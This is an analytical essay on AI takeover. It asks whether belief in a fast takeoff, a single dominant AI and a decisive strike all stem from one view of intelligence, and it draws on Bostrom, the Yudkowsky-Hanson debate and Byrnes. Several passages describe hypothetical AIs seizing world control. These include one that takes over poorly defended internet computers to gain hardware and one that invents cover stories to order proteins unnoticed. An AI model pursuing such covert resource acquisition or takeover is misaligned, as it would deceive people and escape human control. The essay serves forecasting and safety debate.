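# General intelligence as the common cause of beliefs about fast AI takeover

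## The three claims and the view of intelligence said to lie behind them

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world's future and people lose the power to take it back. Writers disagree about how likely it is and what it would look like. In one well-known version, an AI about as capable as a person becomes vastly more capable within weeks, leaves every rival far behind, and then takes control in a single move that nobody can stop. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known person to hold all three of these beliefs.

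People who accept one of these beliefs often seem to accept the others. One explanation is that all three come from a single opinion about intelligence, namely that it rests on a compact method that is powerful once someone finds it and that its owners can improve quickly. If so, the views of a hundred people who hold all three beliefs may be closer to one judgement than to a hundred independent ones, which matters to anyone combining their forecasts.

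### Three claims about takeover

A fast takeoff, or "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months. For example, an AI might do the work of one competent engineer in March and outthink every research laboratory on Earth by May. The foreword to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the word for a particular mechanism, in which general AIs improve their own capabilities very quickly. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, classified takeoffs differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for a reading group, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The March-to-May takeoff is therefore only moderate on Bostrom's scale, though it too would leave governments and competitors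 very little time to react.

A single dominant actor is one AI system, company or state that ends up far ahead of all others, such as a company whose AI does more research in a week than all its competitors do in a year. This is usually called a unipolar outcome, and its opposite is a multipolar one. Bostrom had earlier coined the related but broader term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge.

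A decisive strike is the use of an overwhelming lead in one sudden move that nobody can resist or reverse. For example, an AI might disable the world's armies and communications in one night. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage and defined it in *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination".

A country can have such an advantage without using it. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's page on the relevant chapter, one participant suggested that the first American atomic bombs may have amounted to a decisive advantage, had the United States been willing to bomb Soviet cities and keep bombing. The United States did not try this, and another participant doubted it would have worked, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry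 to Germany.

*Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), points out that world domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since an actor able to wreck the world may be unable to rule it. So a person can reject the decisive strike and still expect a catastrophe. The three claims concern speed, the distribution of power, and the way control changes hands, and they don't settle whether a powerful AI would have harmful aims.

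### Eight combinations

Each claim can be true or false regardless of whether the other two are true, so there are eight possible positions. In the table, "yes" means a person thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

| Fast takeoff | Single dominant actor | Decisive strike | The world this person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | One AI leaps ahead within weeks and seizes control at a stroke |
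| yes | yes | no | One AI leaps ahead, but cannot take over by force or never tries |
| yes | no | yes | Many AIs leap together, and a coalition of them seizes control |
| yes | no | no | Many AIs leap together and hold each other in check |
| no | yes | yes | One project builds a lead over years, then seizes control |
| no | yes | no | One company or government slowly becomes supreme, with no seizure |
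| no | no | yes | Many AIs spread through the economy over years, then revolt together |
| no | no | no | AI improves gradually, many actors own it, and no one takes over at a stroke |

The rows with a strike but no dominant actor are consistent, because a decisive advantage is by definition a huge lead over somebody, and a group can hold that lead. A thousand AI systems of equal strength, for example, could together hold an overwhelming lead over humanity.

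In other pairs, it is easier to hold one claim without the other. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because of a historical trend in which bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend would continue even without a sudden leap in AI. Conversely, *The Polarity Problem*, an analysis of how safe a world with one or several surviving AIs would be, assumes that every general AI can improve itself recursively and will do so if able, but it leaves open how many AIs would survive. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes the next AI systems better.

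Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, listed what makes the best competitor in a field pull far ahead of the rest. Two items on his list matter most for AI. Competitors differ more in quality when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on thousands of small ones, and they differ less when information leaks, because rivals copy the leader. Neither is about how fast the field as a whole is moving. If secrets leak within days, a dozen laboratories could advance together even in a very fast takeoff.

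If the common-cause explanation is right, most people should hold the positions in the top or bottom row, and few should hold the mixed positions in the six rows between. If intelligence is compact, powerful and quickly improvable, the whole story becomes plausible, and if it is none of these, the story loses its main support.

### The compact view of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a plain example of each property, though he uses them to argue for a particular scenario.

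He cites the human genome as evidence for compactness. The genome has about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte of data, and must hold the plan for the brain along with the rest of the body. Whatever makes people intelligent must therefore have a fairly short description, at least before learning begins. This is decent evidence that a short recipe exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find it soon or that existing AI is on the way to it.

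On power, he points out that one brain design, with almost no biological change, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with survival on the African savannah. On the compact view, an artificial version would have the same range of abilities, so an AI that had mastered programming could run a factory or plan a military campaign without a separate research effort for each.

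His example of quick improvement is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a great deal of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. The comparison is suggestive, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program can generate unlimited practice for itself. Running a company or curing a disease doesn't allow this, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the same pattern would hold for such tasks.

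Each property supports some of the claims. Quick improvement makes a fast takeoff more likely. Compactness makes a dominant actor more likely, because when the recipe is short, quality depends on a few crucial choices, and one team may find them first. But a short recipe is also easy to steal or rediscover, which makes a dominant actor less likely. Power makes a decisive strike more likely, since a takeover requires skill in many fields at once. Together, the properties make all three claims more likely but don't logically entail any of them, so someone could fully accept the compact view and still fall in a middle row.

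### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might overtake people quickly is older than the field of AI. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

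Good's (1965) argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* was about speed, and assumed nothing about how many such machines there would be or whether one would attack. It also did not depend on there being a simple method for producing intelligence, and Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

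Bostrom's book put speed and domination into one framework, taking them in successive chapters. His model of speed, as Grace reports it, is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. If the system does most of the work on itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence again rises by a fixed amount per month. Good's loop therefore produces an explosion only if the system also remains easy to improve, which is the claim made in the compact view.

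Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be very low if one last key insight arrived when everything else was in place, and he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace was unconvinced. She thought the most disputable step in his argument concerned the period before "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. His conclusion seemed to her to require either explosive growth before crossover or a crossover very soon after the system reached human level. A commenter on her summary objected that late, decisive insights seem rare in large projects of any kind, and that Bostrom had given no reason to expect one in AI.

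The idea that views about takeoff follow from views about intelligence also appears in later attempts to map the whole dispute. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a computer model of the arguments about AI risk, the takeoff section takes its main inputs from other sections, one of which covers analogies and general assumptions about intelligence. The model maps how the arguments connect, but whether people's beliefs are connected in the same way is a separate empirical question.

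### Common cause and screening off

Two neighbours' lamps often go out at the same moment because they share a power supply, though neither lamp affects the other. Statisticians call a factor like the power supply a common cause. We can test whether it is the whole explanation by looking only at evenings when the supply held. If it is, knowing that one lamp is out on those evenings doesn't help predict whether the other is. Statisticians then say that the common cause "screens off" each lamp from the other.

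To apply the test to beliefs, researchers would group people by their view of intelligence and check whether, within each group, those who accept a fast takeoff are still more likely to accept a decisive strike. If the correlation disappears, the view of intelligence accounts for it.

Suppose half of a group holds the compact view. People in that half accept each of the three claims with probability 0.8, and people in the other half accept each with probability 0.1. Within each half, the three probabilities are independent. Across the whole group, 45% accept any given claim, the average of 80% and 10%. The share accepting all three is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, or about 26%. If acceptance of the claims were unrelated across the whole group, the share would be 0.45³, or about 9%.

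| | Accept all three | Accept one or two | Accept none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with the compact view | 51% | 48% | 1% |
| Other half | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |
| Whole group | 26% | 38% | 37% |
| Group with unrelated claims, 45% accepting each | 9% | 74% | 17% |

In the whole group, someone who accepts one claim has a 72% probability of accepting a second, compared with 23% for someone who rejects the first. Within the compact half, people have an 80% probability of accepting the second claim whether or not they accept the first, and within the other half the probability is 10% either way. Which half a person belongs to therefore fully screens off one claim from the other.

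Even here, with a perfect common cause, 38% of people hold mixed positions, so a few prominent people in the middle rows do not refute the explanation. Evidence against it would be a share of mixed positions close to the 74% that unrelated claims would produce, or a correlation that persists among people who agree about intelligence. A persistent correlation could mean that one claim leads people directly to another, or that some other factor, such as membership of the same community, influences their beliefs. It could also come from a crude measure. A yes-or-no survey question about intelligence groups together people with quite different opinions, so some correlation will remain within each group even if the explanation is correct.

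The test also cannot show which belief came first. Some people might become convinced of a sudden takeover, adopt the compact view because it makes sense of that conviction, and then infer the remaining claims from it. Their beliefs would pass the test as well as those of people who began with that view. To distinguish the two groups, we would need to know how people reasoned, or see what happens to their other beliefs when their view of intelligence changes.

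### Between people and within one person

Correlation between different people's beliefs in the claims is easy to confuse with dependence between the claims in one person's own probabilities. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a clear example of such dependence in the 2014 discussion under Grace's page on decisive advantage. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would probably give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such change, he saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional, and he thought an abrupt change was not too likely. Someone who reasons this way rejects the claims but still treats them as strongly dependent on each other.

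Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person thinks a fast takeoff is 10% likely, and that a single dominant actor is 60% likely if the takeoff is fast and 5% likely if it is not. Her overall probability of a dominant actor is then 10.5%, and a survey would record her as rejecting both claims. But her probability that both come true is 6%, about six times what it would be if she treated the claims as independent.

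The reverse also happens. In the half-and-half group, 0.8 and 0.1 can instead be the probabilities that members of the two halves assign to each claim, with every member treating the claims as unrelated. The group's average for each claim is then 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives 9% for the full scenario. But if each member first works out a probability for the full scenario, those answers average 26%. The gap comes entirely from the disagreement between the two halves, which is lost when a forecast averages each claim separately.

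So the cases should help answer two questions. The first is whether a single view of intelligence produces these beliefs, or whether they come from several views that people often hold together, or from a community that passes on all the beliefs at once. The second is how to pool forecasts if a single view does produce them. Most of the disagreement about takeover would then be about one underlying question, and adding more forecasters from the same two camps would mainly measure the size of the camps.

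## Yudkowsky and Hanson: opposite views of intelligence, opposite conclusions

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson, who then wrote for the same blog, argued for several weeks about whether a single AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one probably would. Hanson also expected very rapid growth, but he thought it would spread across the whole economy. They also disagreed sharply about what intelligence is, which makes the debate a good first test of the common-cause explanation. If that explanation is right, each man's conclusions should follow from his view of intelligence, perhaps with some further premises.

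In the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its engineers have found a set of tools that help improve one another, and they plan to keep improving them in private until the company can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but within a few years the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team with an AI should do any better than UberTool.

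### A few insights and a small team

Yudkowsky's answer starts from his definition of a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling a car's parts almost never produces something that can travel, but a designer reliably finds one of the few arrangements that work. Natural selection also finds rare designs, but only by trying small changes to existing ones. People can use insight, which Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with Newton's calculus as the example. He suggested that AI programmers with insights into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over those without them.

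This step relies on compactness, since a small team can only succeed if there are few things to discover. Yudkowsky also suspected that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, could run a mind about as formidable as a person's, so the team wouldn't need much hardware. According to the essay *Tracing the steps*, his scenario in a 2011 debate with Hanson was "a brain in a box in a basement".

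Yudkowsky drew his evidence mainly from human evolution. People and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he took this as a slight hint that there is a threshold at which a few last changes turn a mediocre mind into a powerful general one. But he also thought that humans had pulled ahead through many improvements, each of which made the next more likely. For example, modelling other minds may have helped our ancestors to model their own, which may have helped with language. An engineer who had to repeat all those steps would be closer to Engelbart's position than to Newton's.

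Even a compact insight gives a team a lead only if the team finds it well before anyone else and keeps it from leaking. Yudkowsky accepted that leaks narrow the gap between competitors, so he and Hanson disagreed mostly about how much would leak. He pointed out that AI projects at the time had such different designs that they could hardly exchange anything their programs had learned. Even two copies of one program that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it and have no common language for them. By the time AIs understood AI theory well enough to sell each other improvements, he expected one of them to have taken off.

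This is a reasonable argument that learned knowledge would not spread, but a weaker argument that the original insight would not. Yudkowsky granted that abstract insights would be easier to trade than other kinds of improvement, and that a major new algorithm might be well worth selling. A human engineer who remembered such an algorithm could also take it to a competitor.

### Feedback and sudden progress

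Yudkowsky's case for speed rests on feedback. Natural selection designed the human brain, but brains did not redesign natural selection. People later invented writing and science, but could not use them to rewire their own brains. In each case the thing doing the designing stayed roughly fixed while its products accumulated. An AI able to rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part.

Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends each payment, she receives $30 over three years. If she uses the payments to buy more bonds, her income grows each year and the total rises exponentially. Mathematically, a quantity that depended on time, y = f(t), now grows at a rate that depends on its own size, dy/dt = f(y).

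Yudkowsky said clearly that feedback doesn't always produce an explosion. A compiler (a program that translates code into a faster form) can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised some of its own rules of thumb, made a few further revisions and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky illustrated the dividing line with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether a reaction grows depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. In Fermi's reactor the number reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes; at 0.9994 it would have died away.

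Yudkowsky therefore expected self-improvement either to flatline or to accelerate explosively ("FOOM"). A takeoff at a pace comfortable for people would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called a narrow keyhole. He also argued that returns had not diminished so far. His evidence was that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on hominid brains, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

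A slowly improving AI could also cross the line by acquiring more resources. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, and every later improvement runs on thousands of times as much hardware. He contrasted this with the hominid brain, which took about five million years to grow fivefold.

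This step relies on quick improvability and on the extra premise that nothing outside the AI slows the loop down. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that an AI can invent many hypotheses in a cellar but must test them in the world, citing the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator. If most improvements require long experiments or new factories, a smarter designer shortens only part of each round of improvement.

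Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a jump and said they didn't all have to be true. Some have little to do with whether intelligence has a compact recipe, such as the fact that processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. He could therefore stop believing in a compact recipe and still expect AI to advance quickly, which the simplest version of the common-cause explanation doesn't allow for.

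Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's account of fixed and changing designers was new and untested, and that social scientists had long studied the causes of innovation. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had so far explained only how fast capability would grow overall, not how unequal the winners and losers would be.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more rigorous in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report from his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His summary, *New report*, asks what returns an investment in thinking brings, whether the system can reinvest them to make itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively. He wanted each side to draw its curve of returns on investment and state which curves history had already ruled out, as MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics”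 Released* (2013) explains. He thought, for example, that the growth of hominid brains showed that extra brain tissue had become more worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved.

One equation captures much of the question, although it greatly simplifies his text:

dI/dt = I^k

Here I is the intelligence of a system that does all its own research, t is time, and k measures the returns on reinvestment. Suppose the system starts at I = 1 and becomes four times as intelligent. If k = 0.5, it now improves twice as fast as at the start. If k = 1, it improves four times as fast, and if k = 2, sixteen times. In Bostrom's terms, the system becomes harder to improve as it gets smarter when k = 0.5, stays equally hard when k = 1, and becomes easier when k = 2. Solving the equation gives these results:

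| k | Intelligence at time t | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

When k = 2, intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. No physical system can do that, so the equation must fail before then. When k = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When k = 0.5, the system keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

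The equation does not specify the unit of time. If the unit is a year, the system with k = 1 needs almost seven years to become a thousand times as intelligent, which is too slow to be a foom. If it is a week, even the system with k = 0.5 becomes ten times as intelligent in about a month. A fast takeoff therefore depends on the initial speed as well as the returns.

The equation also casts doubt on the keyhole, because a wide range of values of k, anything between 0 and 1, gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* similarly complained that no special value separates fast from slow, and asked why Yudkowsky didn't simply estimate the growth rate.

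In reply to another critic, Yudkowsky said that without predicting an asteroid's path, one can estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he thought that only a small part of the range of speeds at which a machine might improve would seem gradual to people. The critic answered that people would do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, so its progress would begin at a human pace. The critic's argument seems to me the better one for the early stages, but it is weaker once the AI does most of the research. Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the dispute, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes.

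In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that intelligence can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round instead takes a month and adds I² to the system's intelligence, I, a system that starts at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five months. The total stays finite at every date, but the takeoff is still fast in any sense that matters to governments. Ord's result corrects the mathematics of the explosion without ruling out a sudden one, and it shows that the time needed to train and test each new system is important.

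Such equations put intelligence on a single scale, keep k constant, ignore limits on hardware and describe one system with no competitors. Yudkowsky would have agreed that they leave out a great deal. He wrote in 2008 that no mathematics would predict the path of a hard takeoff, because the real path would contain jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls. He raises the question of a single winner in a separate section of the 2013 report, on local and distributed explosions.

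### From thinking power to control

The step from fast AI progress to AI control relies on the claim that general intelligence is powerful. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do biology research as people do would need a whole mind, and so could learn many other jobs. He thought an AI with human skill in one field of research and no others was about as unlikely as an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He also thought that one large mind would outperform many small ones, just as one human outperforms four chimpanzees with a similar total brain volume.

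Yudkowsky and Hanson disputed how such a mind would get physical power. Hanson said that an AI that had to rely on distant factories would struggle to build what it needed unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that laboratories already ordered proteins by mail, that a socially skilled AI could invent cover stories, and that ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, are fairly general molecular factories. Hanson replied that a "week-old box" would then have to know how to turn a few mail-order proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

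This exchange shows that Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI so good at designing things that it can largely do without the slow experiments, suppliers and factories everyone else depends on. Skill in many fields isn't enough. The AI must also succeed before anyone stops it.

The first system wins only if its lead also lasts. According to *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an archived blog post, this requires self-improvement to be the fastest way for the AI to become more capable. If the AI could progress faster by buying hardware or using other people's discoveries, its rivals could do so too, and its own improvements would matter less.

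Yudkowsky expected a single actor to become dominant, but he thought humans would be in danger even if none did. He considered a world in which many AIs trade improvements and take off together, and concluded that people would still be left behind because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain.

### Hanson's stock of tools

Hanson thinks the key to intelligence is having many separate tools, none of them fully general, according to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, in its *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Academic subjects often reduce to a few simple principles, but living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to do the same. He reads the research on human evolution this way too, tracing language and culture to several modest changes in the brain rather than a new design.

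Hanson compared an inventor of superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hopes to forge "industry" and wave it around in the town square. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places, so no one person could have controlled it.

Hanson thought ability depends on thousands of components, so a team would need thousands of improvements to pull far ahead, and it would probably find that other people had made most of them. He accepted that better software helps people write better software, but he thought this feedback would help nearly everyone about equally, so it would speed up the whole economy without giving one project much of an advantage. His main question for Yudkowsky was therefore how one project could innovate faster than everyone else combined.

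*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson describes the answer he found hardest to believe. In what he describes as the standard scenario of a local explosion, a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in the architecture of AI software, and everything else follows from that discovery.

Hanson made this point again in an essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023*. He argues that technical advances rarely come in one large lump, rarely improve a wide range of abilities, and, when powerful, rarely stay secret within one project, so an advance with all three features must be rarer still.

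How much rarer depends on his view of intelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each feature appears in one advance in ten. If the features are unrelated, one advance in a thousand has all three. But on the compact view, a large discovery about general intelligence would automatically improve a wide range of abilities. The first two features would then occur together, and the figure would be closer to one in a hundred. The argument is therefore less convincing to someone who already holds the compact view.

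History only partly supports Hanson's view. He admits that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. But the founders of farming and industry gained much smaller advantages over everyone else, which he attributes mainly to information leaking more easily.

### Fast growth in the emulation economy

Hanson's forecast is a problem for the simple version of the common-cause explanation. He expects that engineers may one day build brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains that are detailed enough to behave as the originals would. Nobody would need to understand intelligence to make one. Each copy would have all the skills its original had acquired over a lifetime, and firms could run more copies as fast as they could build computers. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson compared the disruption to the Industrial Revolution, or even to the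 arrival of farming.

Hanson estimates the speed of the AI transition from earlier ones, each of which moved the world to a faster rate of growth. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky objected to a projection that the economy would double every month. The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double, and one that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the transition to this faster growth to take roughly a decade, perhaps with another transition following within a year or two. The same critic asks what justifies extending the trend at all, which is a fair question because Hanson has only a handful of past transitions to extrapolate from.

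Very fast growth can still have many winners. Suppose that the first firm with working emulations starts with 0.1% of the world's output and doubles every month, while the rest of the world stands still. After three months it produces about 0.8% of the world's output. If thousands of other firms then get the same technology and grow as quickly, the pioneer will be rich but far from dominant. If nobody else gets it for ten months, the pioneer will produce as much as everyone else combined. The outcome depends on whether the technology spreads within a few doublings, and Hanson expects it to spread.

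Brain emulations would begin at human level, so Hanson's scenario isn't quite a fast takeoff. But it is close enough to show that someone can reject the compact view of intelligence and still expect machines to transform the world very quickly, because copying brains allows rapid growth even if intelligence is a huge collection of tools. Hanson's doubts about a dominant actor and a decisive strike do come largely from his view of intelligence, so the common cause explains his beliefs about the distribution of power better than his beliefs about speed.

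### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. On this view, it matters less which company or country gets ahead, since the builder would die too.

Reviewers disagreed about how much of the 2008 argument remains in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier says that roughly the first two thirds of the book is the old story, in which an AI's values become warped beyond recognition as it fooms. One of the book's defenders replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In a comment there, Collier agreed that "FOOM" had been the wrong word, but maintained that the book's scenario only makes sense if there is a radical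 discontinuity between the first AI with general intelligence and the systems before it.

This distinction matters for the common-cause explanation because a discontinuity could come from recursive self-improvement or from an ordinary training run that crossed a threshold of ability. Yudkowsky has since become less definite about the level of ability at which foom would start, too. He is confident that an AI well above the level of the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann would foom, but less sure the further below that level it is. He has also acknowledged that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, scaled and generalised much earlier and faster than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

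A reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason made a harsher criticism in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares smuggle their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The criticism fits the 2008 debate quite well. Yudkowsky had defined a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets, including chosen futures among all the possible ones. If a machine has vastly more of that ability than all of humanity, by definition it can usually get the future it aims for. Hanson's definition is closer to an average score over many mental tasks, and a high score doesn't settle who would win a war. But Yudkowsky's definition doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that powerful, so he still has to argue for that, the most disputed part of his case.

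The authors' argument also requires the AI to have aims that conflict with human survival, which doesn't follow from compactness, power or quick improvement. In *Book Review*, published in the newsletter Changing Lanes, the reviewer sees this as the main gap and says the authors never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer does mention an Anthropic experiment that might be an early sign of an AI doing so.

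Other readers accept much of the argument about speed but reject the near-certainty of disaster. In the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, someone who appears to be the philosopher William MacAskill says he never argued against a 10% chance of ruin, and that he too has written about the need to slow the intelligence explosion.

The book therefore relies less on a single view of intelligence than Yudkowsky's 2008 argument did. The power of general intelligence still explains why the AI would win, but the outcome now depends heavily on the AI's aims, and an intelligence explosion is only one of the ways it might get far enough ahead. If Collier is right, the book's argument still requires a sudden jump in AI capability. Byrnes proposes that a simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered could cause one.

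## Byrnes: the full scenario from an undiscovered simple algorithm

Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies brain algorithms as a research fellow at Astera. When he published *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025, most people in AI safety were thinking about large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and he guessed that more than 95% of them expected these models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. Byrnes thinks language models will never get there. He expects someone to discover a quite different learning algorithm, probably within 5 to 25 years, and superintelligence to follow with little computing power, little further research and almost no warning.

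Byrnes says his disagreement with his colleagues stems from this premise. From it he derives a fast takeoff, a single AI ahead of all others and the means for a decisive strike, so his post is a good place to check how many beliefs about takeover one view of intelligence can lead to.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes expects someone to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and his main evidence that it exists is the human brain. He relies more on the structure of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, than on the small size of the genome. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and the parts that handle language look much like the parts that handle vision. Byrnes concludes that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts in a random state and learns whatever its inputs require. Engineers could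 then ignore much of the complexity in the rest of the brain, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting.

One commenter objected that farming, one of Byrnes's examples of what this single design achieved, grew out of techniques that hunter-gatherers already used on wild plants. The objection undermines that example, but computers and rockets did not develop from hunter-gatherer techniques.

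Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. A correct and complete theory would let programmers write software that could learn to do what people do. Nobody has written such software, so Byrnes infers that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

One objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, even though the proof may be elegant. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but they don't show that this algorithm will.

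Other readers questioned whether the algorithm is missing at all. One argued that deep learning already is the simple core, because several rival designs perform about as well as the Transformer, the design behind most language models, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. In this reader's view, people overlook the method's simplicity because they expected something more elegant. Another, who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspected that the cortex does roughly the same job as a Transformer. On that view, language models lack the deeper structures, which engineers could add to existing systems. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too.

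So Byrnes's scenario requires that the method behind intelligence is compact, that existing AI doesn't use it, and that nobody is close to finding it. Someone who agrees that the method is compact, but thinks engineers have been using it for years, has much less reason to expect a sudden jump.

### From a graphics card to superintelligence

Byrnes gives unusually specific numbers for what happens after the discovery.

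| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate | Comparison he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level AI from scratch | About one gaming graphics card | 1,000 times less computation than language models used in 2022 |
| Research needed between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligent | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs automate AI research |
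| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years | Four years or more of visible upheaval in gradual scenarios |
| One training run, from random state to adult level | A couple of weeks | Decades for a human brain |
| Actors able to train a superintelligence once the method is known | Tens of thousands | About five giant companies |

His estimates of hardware and training time are consistent with each other. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 23 days to do that many. Byrnes expects researchers to use roughly ten chips, since a single gaming card might take many months. But the estimate is a guess that he says rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

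One commenter objected that a gaming card has too little memory. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. Even if a hundredth of the connections were enough, at two bits each, the system would need about 250 gigabytes. Ten data-centre chips could hold 250 gigabytes but not 100 terabytes. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim about one gaming card, but has much less effect on the claim that training would be cheap. Another commenter put a human lifetime of brain computation at 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times Byrnes's figure, and priced it at about $200,000, which a small company could still afford.

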